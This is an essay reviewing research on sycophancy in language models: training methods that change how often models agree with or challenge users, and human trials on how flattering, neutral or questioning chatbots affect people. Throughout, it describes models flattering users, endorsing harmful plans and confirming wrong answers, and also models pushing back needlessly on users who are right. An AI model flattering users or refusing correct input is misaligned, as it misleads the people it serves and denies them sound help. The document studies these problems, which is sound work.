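Suppose 100 users are right and 100 are wrong, and a model agrees with 90 of the first group and 60 of the second, an overall agreement rate of 75%. After training, the rate falls to 60%. The model may now agree with 85 users who are right and 35 who are wrong, which is a large improvement. Or it may agree with 60 of each, in which case it corrects no more mistakes than before and challenges 40 people who were right, up from 10.

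A simple measure of a model's judgement is how often it agrees with users who are right minus how often it agrees with users who are wrong. Measuring only the second rate isn't enough, because a model that disputes everything would get a perfect score of zero. In this example, the difference starts at 30 percentage points and becomes 50 in the good case and 0 in the bad one.

### Changing the question the labeller answers

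*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a change in rater instructions. The researchers wanted models to consider other people affected by their advice. They kept the training procedure the same and changed only how the labeller, a language model, judged answers.

For each request, a frozen copy of the small model Qwen3-8B lists people with a stake in it and keeps the three most relevant. The model in training writes ten answers, some of them from those people's points of view, so that at least a few challenge the user. The frozen copy then plays the user and each of these people, and judges whether that person could accept each answer. Training favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes. In the café example, the spouse who owns half the savings could veto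 answer A however much the user liked it.

In the comparison version, the model picked the answer it preferred from each pair. The researchers tested both versions on 1,000 new requests for advice, for which they also had answers written by people. Another language model judged whether each answer openly endorsed or criticised what the user was doing. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among the answers that did either, and multiplying this rate by the number of those answers gives the counts below.

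| | Openly endorses | Openly criticises | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 95 | 20 | 82.6% |
| Trained on plain preferences | 152 | 19 | 88.9% |
| Trained on vetoes | 137 | 145 | 48.6% |
| People | 190 | 193 | 49.6% |

Training on labellers' plain preferences produced no extra criticism, while training on their vetoes made criticism about seven times as common. But the veto-trained model also openly endorsed users more often than the untrained one, so its endorsement rate fell only because it criticised them so much more. The rate also leaves out answers that endorse the user by implication. By subtraction, these made up about 85% of the untrained model's answers, 66% of the veto-trained model's and 52% of people's.

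The close match with people is less impressive because the researchers had chosen their training settings to match the human rate on other prompts from the same dataset. The model's rate was also still falling when they stopped, from 83.4% after one round of training to 70.1% after two and 45.0% after three. A team using this method has to decide how critical the model should become and stop training at that point.

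Other tests suggest that the models' judgement improved as well. On Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had blamed the author, training cut how often models sided with the author from 75.0% to 34.1%. Some of the added pushback was needless, as the trained Qwen model also blamed more authors whom readers had cleared. When the models were given the same conflict from each side in turn, they cleared both narrators 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%, and the Qwen model showed no general lean towards criticism.

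In the first round, the simulated people vetoed answers that challenged the user about as often as answers that endorsed the user (84% and 85%), so the labels did not simply reward criticism.

Telling the untrained model to consider the people affected achieved part of the effect of training. This prompt reduced endorsement to 68.1% on ordinary advice. On statements of intent to do harm, endorsement fell from 52.3% to 12.7%, compared with 2.8% after veto training. Prompts may therefore be enough for many blatant cases, while training adds more in everyday advice.

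The experiment is a good reason for teams to ask human raters who else an answer affects. It is weaker evidence about how much the question would help, since people may already think of the spouse more often than Qwen3-8B does.

### Training a model to interrupt

A model can add helpful friction without telling anyone that they are wrong. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to interrupt groups with prompts to reflect. In one task, a group sees four cards, such as A, D, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, but the 4 is tempting. The model could usefully interrupt to ask what the group would learn from turning over the 4. In a second task, three people work out the weights of coloured blocks.

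People rarely interrupt each other like this, only about 3.5 times per group in 500 conversations about the cards. So the researchers had GPT-4o read parts of the conversations, describe where participants' beliefs conflicted, write possible interruptions and score them out of ten. This gave them about 68,600 training pairs for the cards and 56,700 for the blocks. Two people checked 50 pairs from each task and mostly agreed with each other about which interruption was better.

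The training method resembles DPO. It measures how much further training has raised the log-probability of the better interruption than that of the worse one. It calculates this margin twice, once with the description of the conflicting beliefs in the prompt (M₁) and once without it (M₂), and minimises

(1 − β(M₁ + M₂))²

The first margin ties the interruption to a particular misunderstanding. The second lets the model keep learning when the description is poor. The loss is smallest when β(M₁ + M₂) equals 1, so training doesn't keep widening the gap between the two interruptions, as ordinary DPO can.

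GPT-4o then compared each trained model's interruptions with those of a model that had only imitated high-scoring examples. On the card task, it chose the new method's interruptions 75.7% of the time, DPO's 70.8% and PPO's 68.9%. On transcripts of real groups weighing blocks, the new method scored 90.9% and DPO 89.0%, a gap well within the margin of error. Ordinary DPO gained most of the benefit from the same pairs, so the content of the labels seems to have mattered more than the algorithm. But GPT-4o had also written and scored the training data, and no group of people heard the interruptions.

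In a later dissertation, *The Generative Friction Trilogy*, Nath (2026) tested what happens after the interruption. GPT-4o played all the members of a group over 15 turns while a trained model interrupted them. On the card task, groups found the right answer in 60% of conversations with the friction method, 48% with DPO and 29% with simple imitation. A model that imitated the best interruptions from whole conversations reached 54%, but 100 conversations are too few to distinguish that from 60%. Groups interrupted by a trained model also agreed on more points, and sooner, than groups interrupted by an untrained one.

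Nath then told the simulated members to acknowledge each interruption but not act on it. Accuracy on the cards fell from 60% to 45% with the friction method and from 48% to 27% with DPO. On the blocks, the friction method's correct conclusions fell only slightly, from 14.9 to 14.2. Nath concludes that even optimal interventions fail without suitable responses from collaborators. "Fail" is a strong word for these results, but the outcome does depend on what other people do with the model's words. Standard preference training treats those words as if they directly determined the outcome.

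A question about the café's rent achieves nothing if the user replies that it will work out and signs the lease. A rater who reads only one answer can't know whether the question changed anything, which is another reason to have raters read whole conversations.

### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the reverse, training models to be warmer, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers. No rater chose between answers, so the study is evidence about training models to imitate answers, not about training them on preference labels.

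The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 4.9 higher on trivia, and 7.4 higher on average across the four sets. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

After the warm training, only the smallest model did noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge, and none did noticeably worse on mathematics. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on a cold, concise version of the same answers. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

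That control is also evidence against making a model curt to improve its judgement. After cold training, only one of the three models became more accurate, and the other two stayed about the same.

The experiment doesn't prove that warmth always makes models less accurate. Its main tests used factual questions with clear answers. The researchers also defined a warm style to include validating language, along with empathy and informal wording, so the training may have taught the models to validate claims as well as feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but nobody has shown that such examples remove the trade-off.

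### Penalising agreement

A developer could leave the labels alone and correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. When the user is wrong, the reward for an answer becomes

r − λ if the answer agrees, and r if it doesn't

with a penalty of

λ = max(0, (1/s) × ln(m₁/m₀))

As before, s is the strength of optimisation. m₁ is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. If training would reduce agreement anyway, m₁ is no larger than m₀ and the penalty is zero.

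In the café example, answer A scores 0.20 higher than B, so the penalty for the user with four months of savings is 0.20. With this penalty, the trained model still writes each answer half the time, as the starting model did. Without it, training at strength 5 would have raised A's share to 73%. Of all the ways to prevent that rise, this penalty keeps the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

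The penalty is seriously limited because it only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If the starting model encourages 90% of reckless café plans, the corrected model may still encourage 90% of them. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in open models was already present before preference training began, and this penalty would not reduce it. A developer could choose a larger penalty but would lose the guarantee of making the smallest possible change.

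The penalty also requires the developer to know when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. An answer key can show when the user is wrong on a factual question, but there is none for deciding whose plan is reckless in the café example. A model judge can detect agreement, but it may mistake a neutral answer for a mild endorsement, and training will tend to reinforce answers that score well because of such errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic answers when they used the adjusted reward to choose the best of several answers.

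### Learning when to disagree

When the right answer is known, developers can reward disagreement only when it is justified, but the mix of examples matters. In an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model learned from arithmetic problems in which the user gave the correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model learned to confirm users' wrong answers too.

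Models trained only on examples of mistaken users often reject correct suggestions too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes a test in which a user tentatively suggests the right answers to 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on a dataset of resistance to sycophancy accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how the model reasons about a user's claim, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%, and the models still resisted wrong suggestions well.

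A model trained only on reckless café plans could learn to reject a user's rent figure even when it is correct. Its training examples, like those used to train raters, need to include plenty of users who are right.

Even that may not be enough if giving in to users and learning from them are closely linked. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it with how often they do so when a reliable source endorses it. Across open-weight models, both as released and with measures to reduce sycophancy, the correlation between the two rates was 0.90, so models that yielded less to users also tended to learn less from reliable sources. But the measures were blunt ones, namely prompts and direct changes to the models' internal activity. Training on cases where the user is sometimes right could in principle do better, as the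 reinforcement learning result suggests.

### Friction as a style

A model can also learn to sound challenging without raising a substantive objection. If it ended every reply about a café with "but have you considered the risks?", it would satisfy a careless rater without helping anyone.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) offers some evidence about how much the substance of a challenge matters. A model trained by arguing with itself. It proposed an answer, an opposing role responded, and the model then gave a verdict. The opposition reached the correct answer on 43% of the questions where the first answer was right and on 38% of those where it was wrong, so always resisting or always giving in would not have worked. Removing the content of the disagreement eliminated half to two-thirds of the benefit, but it also removed the part of the training signal that depended on that content, so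 the result doesn't show exactly how much the arguments themselves contributed. The trained model kept its advantage against almost all of 15 challengers that weren't used in training, which suggests that it had learned more than how to handle a single opponent's habits.

Neutral answers can also lack substance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used labels from a model judge to train one model to avoid taking sides. The judge rated 96% of this model's answers to statements of intent to do harm as neutral. Yet the model accepted the user's framing and validated their feelings more than the veto-trained model did. When a user mentioned cheating on a girlfriend, it comforted the user without addressing the cheating. Raters applying the café guideline's fourth statement, about leaving the verdict open, need to distinguish an answer that explains what is still unknown from one that avoids the subject.

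Training for challenge can also damage ordinary helpfulness. The veto-trained model sometimes replied as though it were a character in the user's story, with hurt feelings. It did this in 26.7% of its answers to statements of intent to do harm, until an extra round of training reduced the rate to 4.9%. Its ability to follow instructions on other tasks did not measurably change.

Frequent interruptions do some harm even when each one is sensible. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could stop a group's work. They suggest allowing an interruption only when the task is at risk of failing, or at most once in a set number of remarks.

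### A decisive experiment

An experiment on rater training could settle much of this. It would start from one fine-tuned model and one set of prompts, with two answers to each prompt. A single model should write both answers, because Blank and colleagues found that differences between two writers can teach a model to give in, regardless of what the labels reward.

The researchers would randomly assign raters to two groups. One would take a course on the wellbeing guideline. The other would receive ordinary instructions and a course of the same length on something unrelated to wellbeing, such as using the interface, so that the groups would differ in what they learned but not in how much attention they received. Both groups would judge the same pairs.

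Pay, hours and workload should also match for both groups. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. If one group worked late at night and the other in the morning, tiredness might explain the difference between the groups even if raters within each group agreed closely.

The next step is to train models on each group's labels with identical settings. A third set of models could be trained on the ordinary labels and be given the guideline in the system prompt, to check whether the rater course achieves anything that this simpler method does not.

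The test prompts must be new, and the user should be right in half of them. Some should have known answers. Others should come in pairs, like the two café owners, with the same tone and question but different reserves. People who don't know which model wrote an answer would judge whether it agrees with the user or challenges them, and separately whether it is warm and useful.

Suppose ordinary labels give a model that agrees inappropriately 20% of the time, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the experiment needs about

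(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

test prompts. All 900 must have a user who is wrong, because inappropriate agreement can't occur otherwise. Another 900 with a user who is right would reveal a rise in needless pushback from 15% to 20% equally well.

More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Two runs on the same labels can produce somewhat different models because of the order of the examples and other random choices. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing one run from each group gives a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, before counting any error from the prompts. That is nearly as large as the effect. With ten runs per group, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Each run should use labels from different raters within the group, so that one unusual rater can't decide the result.

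The researchers should state in advance how much extra pushback they would accept. If inappropriate agreement fell from 20% to 15% while needless pushback rose from 10% to 15%, the training would have made the model more disagreeable without improving its judgement.

The rater course might have worked even if the models' behavior didn't change. The starting model could already be so agreeable that preference training had little effect, and Yang and colleagues found that models accept users' framing even before fine-tuning. To check, the researchers could repeat the comparison from the pre-trained model, with each group of raters also choosing the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

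## Whether users are better off with a model that challenges them

Training can make a model better at spotting a bad plan without making its users better off. Users may ignore the warning, resent it or take the question to another chatbot, so only studies of people can show whether challenge helps. Researchers have mostly varied how much a model agrees with users, and rarely how much it challenges them. If people do worse with a flattering model than with a neutral one, developers should remove the flattery, but that result alone doesn't show that they should add challenge.

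### Judgement after one conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. That figure is probably in percentage points, since it matches the average of their results on three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). The 48 is the gap between models and people on ordinary requests for advice, where people endorsed the user in 39% of the answers that openly took a side. The 51 comes from Reddit posts that the researchers picked because readers had blamed the author, which fixed the human rate at zero. The 47 is the models' endorsement rate for statements about harmful or dishonest actions.

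The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each person got either sycophantic answers, which endorsed what they had done, or answers that disapproved of it. In two experiments, people imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers blamed the author, then read a single answer. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after the sycophantic answers than after the disapproving ones.

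| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people talked about their own lives, but a fall of half a point (about 10%) is a lot for one short chat. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements.

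Being willing to apologise is good only if the person owes an apology. Readers had decided whether the person owed one in the imagined conflicts, but nobody heard the other side in the live chats, so a model that told everyone to apologise would have scored well.

The experiments also had no neutral answer, partly because people often took neutral answers as quiet approval, so they can't separate the harm of endorsement from the benefit of disapproval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic model blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. If endorsement and neutrality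 have roughly the same effect, much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproval. That would be evidence in favour of challenging users, though the two teams measured different things.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) chose a task with checkable answers. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, with 10 to 15 minutes and a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed both to behave alike when the student was right, so the study tests the effect of challenging users when they are wrong. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The latter result was indistinguishable from no improvement.

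The effect is large, but the study was small and results varied widely between students. The agreeable chatbot also gave wrong information, so the effect wasn't due only to its failure to challenge students. Both chatbots had help from another model that had seen the solutions and could list each student's misconceptions. The experiment therefore shows how much correction helps when the model knows the answer, which it rarely does for questions about, say, opening a café.

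### Relationships and wellbeing over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, and this one included a model that challenged users. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that, depending on the group, agreed with them, stayed impartial or questioned their views. A fourth group had no chatbot. The conversations were about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

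By the end, people with the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but the sycophantic group came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect to work harder to be understood by a friend, partner or relative (0.18 standard deviations).

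The clearest finding about challenge is that the three models didn't differ in their effect on people's emotional wellbeing. People who talked to the challenging model were less certain of their views, and less inclined to act on the advice they got, than those who talked to the sycophantic one. Losing some certainty would help a café owner with four months of savings, but not one with a year of reserves. The researchers had prompted the challenging model to look for flaws in people's reasoning whether or not there were any. A model that challenged only the people who were wrong might do better, but nobody has tested one in a trial for personal advice.

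*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows how much influence a model's advice has, though the trial did not vary how much the model challenged users. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. More than 60% said they had done so even when the stakes were high.

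Their wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's straight after the conversation, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who had followed the advice reported improved wellbeing, but so did people who had followed advice about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The null result doesn't show that the quality of advice is unimportant, because a single conversation is a weak treatment and a general wellbeing score is an imprecise measure of its effect. The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether people would be better off without one. It does show that many people act on what a model tells them, including on serious decisions.

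### Learning from a model that withholds the answer

Teachers use friction deliberately, so education has the best trials of it. The harm from having no friction is fairly well documented. In three experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some people an AI assistant that would supply any answer on request, then removed it without warning (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). The whole session took about 15 minutes. The table compares these people's results on the last three problems, which they did alone, with the results of people who never had the assistant.

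| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The repeated fractions experiment is the most reliable. In the original, the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but some weak participants had passed that test with the AI's help. The repeat fixed this, and the effect on solving fell to 0.20 standard deviations, while the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

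In that experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't prove that hints are harmless. Liu and colleagues didn't test an assistant that refused to give answers, and they doubt that one would solve the problem while direct answers are easy to get elsewhere.

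Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) ran that test in *Turning Errors into Successes*, with 400 adults who couldn't yet write an equation for a fencing problem. One problem described a rectangular play yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Some participants saw only the correct answer after each attempt. Others also saw an explanation, either a standard one or an AI-generated one about their particular mistake. The last group talked to an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

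People with the questioning tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who got explanations, on test questions like the ones they had practised. Personalised explanations were no better than standard ones. The researchers had predicted that the tutor's questions would bring no benefit, so it is very unlikely that they were looking for this result. But the test came in the same session, and the questioning tutor took nearly twice as long as the alternatives, so some of the gain may have come from the extra practice.

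Longer trials in schools have been less encouraging. In a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, described by Asher and colleagues, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor instructed to guide students without giving answers. It raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what students gain from the same company's exercises without AI, compared with about 0.32 for human tutoring. Students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. In another trial, by Bastani and colleagues, an unrestricted chatbot harmed high-school students' learning. Students whose tutor was limited to hints avoided that harm, but learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

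Much of the difference may come from how the tutor fits into the lesson. Asher and colleagues' tutor stepped in after every attempt, while Khanmigo responded only when students asked. A café owner who has to open a separate "challenge me" mode may use it about as often as those students used Khanmigo.

The largest trial is also the most positive. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed the AI tools. Many built coaches that asked questions, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. On exams taken without AI, these students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) than students in classes that had to wait a term for their tools. But instructors combined several tools, including simulations and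 practice questions, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked.

Challenging users also has drawbacks that average scores can hide. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised an AI that questioned students. Its advantage appeared when students met a new kind of problem. Yet one tutor often overrode it because students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a plan to compare another AI tutor with a version that explains, test students without AI two weeks later, and measure how much challenge they accept before they give up on the tutor. This would isolate the effect of withholding answers much better than the existing trials do.

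Even if challenging users proved helpful in tutoring, that result would apply only partly to advice. A student who wants to pass an exam gains from working out the answer alone, but someone who asks whether they can afford a rent usually wants the answer, and withholding it would be unlikely to help them.

### Why people may prefer the version that serves them worse

If a developer had run these experiments as ordinary A/B tests and looked only at what people liked, they would often have learned nothing or picked the wrong version.

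| Study | What differed | What people preferred | What served them better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement or disapproval | Endorsement | Disapproval, if they were in the wrong |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement or neutrality | Agreement | Neutrality, slightly |
| Bo and colleagues | Agreement or correction | No difference | Correction |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors' AI tools now or later | No clear difference | The AI tools |
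| Asher and colleagues | Explanations or questions | Questions | Questions |

People sometimes can't tell that a model has left them worse off. In Bo and colleagues' study, 71% of the students noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. People may also mistake agreement for fairness. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "honest".

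In other cases people get something they value other than better advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled models, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful. Their preference is sincere, and a company that treated it as an error would misunderstand why people use its model.

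*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) shows that people may be aware of the conflict between what they prefer and what teaches them more. University instructors tried one assistant that asked questions and another that explained. They preferred the version they credited with teaching them more in only 39% of cases. One participant who found the questions frustrating said, "I just want it to give me the solution."

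A longer A/B test doesn't necessarily help. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly well understood by the sycophantic model, and its lead over the neutral one grew. Return visits would also mislead a company, since Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more willing to go back to the sycophantic model.

Still, a developer can't just do the opposite of what users like. People who used the questioning tutor found the session more interesting and less frustrating, even though it took longer. They corrected 64% of their errors through the dialogue, and getting something right after a struggle is pleasant. Someone whose café plan is challenged rarely has that kind of success the same day. Approval is therefore weak evidence for or against personal advice, and the developer needs another measure.

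### The case for warmth

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some mourned the old one as they would a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Anderson and colleagues point out that only months earlier, users had complained about a model that was too affirming.

Experts had views similar to those of the users who complained in August. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a pair of studies with 210 participants, experts rated GPT-4o's advice above GPT-5's on effectiveness, warmth and every other measure except sycophancy. The experts judged only how the advice read and didn't track what happened to anyone who took it, but their ratings suggest that users had lost something besides praise.

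For some people, most of a chatbot's benefit is its warmth. Denton and colleagues review evidence that a responsive chatbot can calm people who are anxious or lonely, and that it can help where seeing a therapist carries a stigma. Some people also use chatbots to talk about their identity without fear of judgement. Someone whose café closed last week may want sympathy before they hear about the mistakes in their business plan.

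Warmth and endorsement can be separated to some degree. Cheng and colleagues varied them independently, and only endorsement changed people's judgement. A developer could therefore keep a friendly tone and remove unearned endorsement, although models fine-tuned for warmth have become less accurate.

Unwanted guidance can also backfire. Psychologists call the urge to resist pressure "reactance", and Anderson and colleagues accept that heavy-handed advice can provoke it. A user who feels lectured about savings may sign the lease partly to show that the decision is theirs.

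Users can also leave a model that challenges them. Suppose 100 people have reckless café plans, and an agreeable model talks 10 of them out of it. With a challenging model, 40 people leave for an agreeable rival, which dissuades 4 of them, while the challenging model dissuades 18 of the 60 who stay. In this invented example, 22 people drop their plans instead of 10, so users as a group do better, but the company loses 40% of them, and an A/B test would mostly measure that loss. The example also leaves out well-prepared owners, who would get more needless pushback and no benefit.

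Letting users choose a style respects their wishes but may not protect those who most need a challenge, because many choose the sycophantic model. Still, 45% of participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment picked one of the other two models, which is a large minority for a company to leave without an option. Those who picked the challenging model tended to say that its advice was the most objective.

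### Checking a model before and after release

A company that can't rely on users' approval has to find out what happened to them afterwards. Before release, it could recruit paid volunteers who face a real decision and randomly assign each one the current model or the new one. They would rate the conversation immediately, as in any A/B test, then answer questions after three weeks and again after several months. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants until the follow-up, so a short delay is practical with a paid panel.

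The company should ask people what they decided and whether they have acted on it, as well as whether they understood the risks and would make the same choice again. To catch needless pushback, it should also ask whether the chatbot discouraged them from doing something they now wish they had done. For tasks with right answers, it should also test what people can do without the model.

Anderson and colleagues also recommend established wellbeing questionnaires, such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers areas like relationships and meaning, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These allow comparison with other research, but they probably won't detect a difference between two versions of a chatbot. In the trials above, neither three weeks of conversations nor a single session had a lasting effect on general wellbeing measures, so an unchanged score doesn't show that a model is harmless.

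Scales are more useful for spotting people who get much worse. Luettgau and colleagues used two-question screens for depression and anxiety. In every group, including the control group that talked about hobbies, about 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold for possible illness. A company without such a control group could easily blame the chatbot for all of these cases, or dismiss a real rise as normal.

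The company also has to decide in advance when these results override approval. Otherwise, a team whose model is popular but has worrying follow-up results will face the kind of choice OpenAI faced in April 2025, and will be under pressure to explain those results away. The rule should name one main outcome, because a team with ten outcomes can usually find one that favours a launch. It should also state how much harm is enough to override approval.

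For example, suppose 20% of people using the current model say they would not make the same choice again. The company could agree to release the new model only if it can rule out a rise of 5 percentage points or more. If the two models are in fact equally good, an 80% chance of passing requires about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

replies for each model. Now suppose regret comes out at 22% with the new model. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points. A conventional test would find no significant difference, and an eager team might call the model safe. Under the rule it fails, because a rise of more than 5 points is still plausible, and the company must collect more data or change the model.

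The rule should apply to personal advice, while approval should remain the measure for tasks like formatting a document. The rule should also cover the opposite case, where people like the new model less but regret fewer decisions. The company might release that model anyway, or first try to make the same challenges in a friendlier tone and repeat the test.

After release, the company can invite ordinary users to opt in to the same short follow-up. Fewer will reply, and they may not be typical, so the company should keep a random share of the volunteers on the previous model for comparison. Anderson and colleagues want developers to repeat their wellbeing evaluations after every major update. Some answers will arrive months after launch, so the rule needs to specify what the company will do if regret crosses the limit, such as restoring the old model for personal advice, and who can order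 it. Publishing the rule before launch would let outsiders check whether the company followed it.
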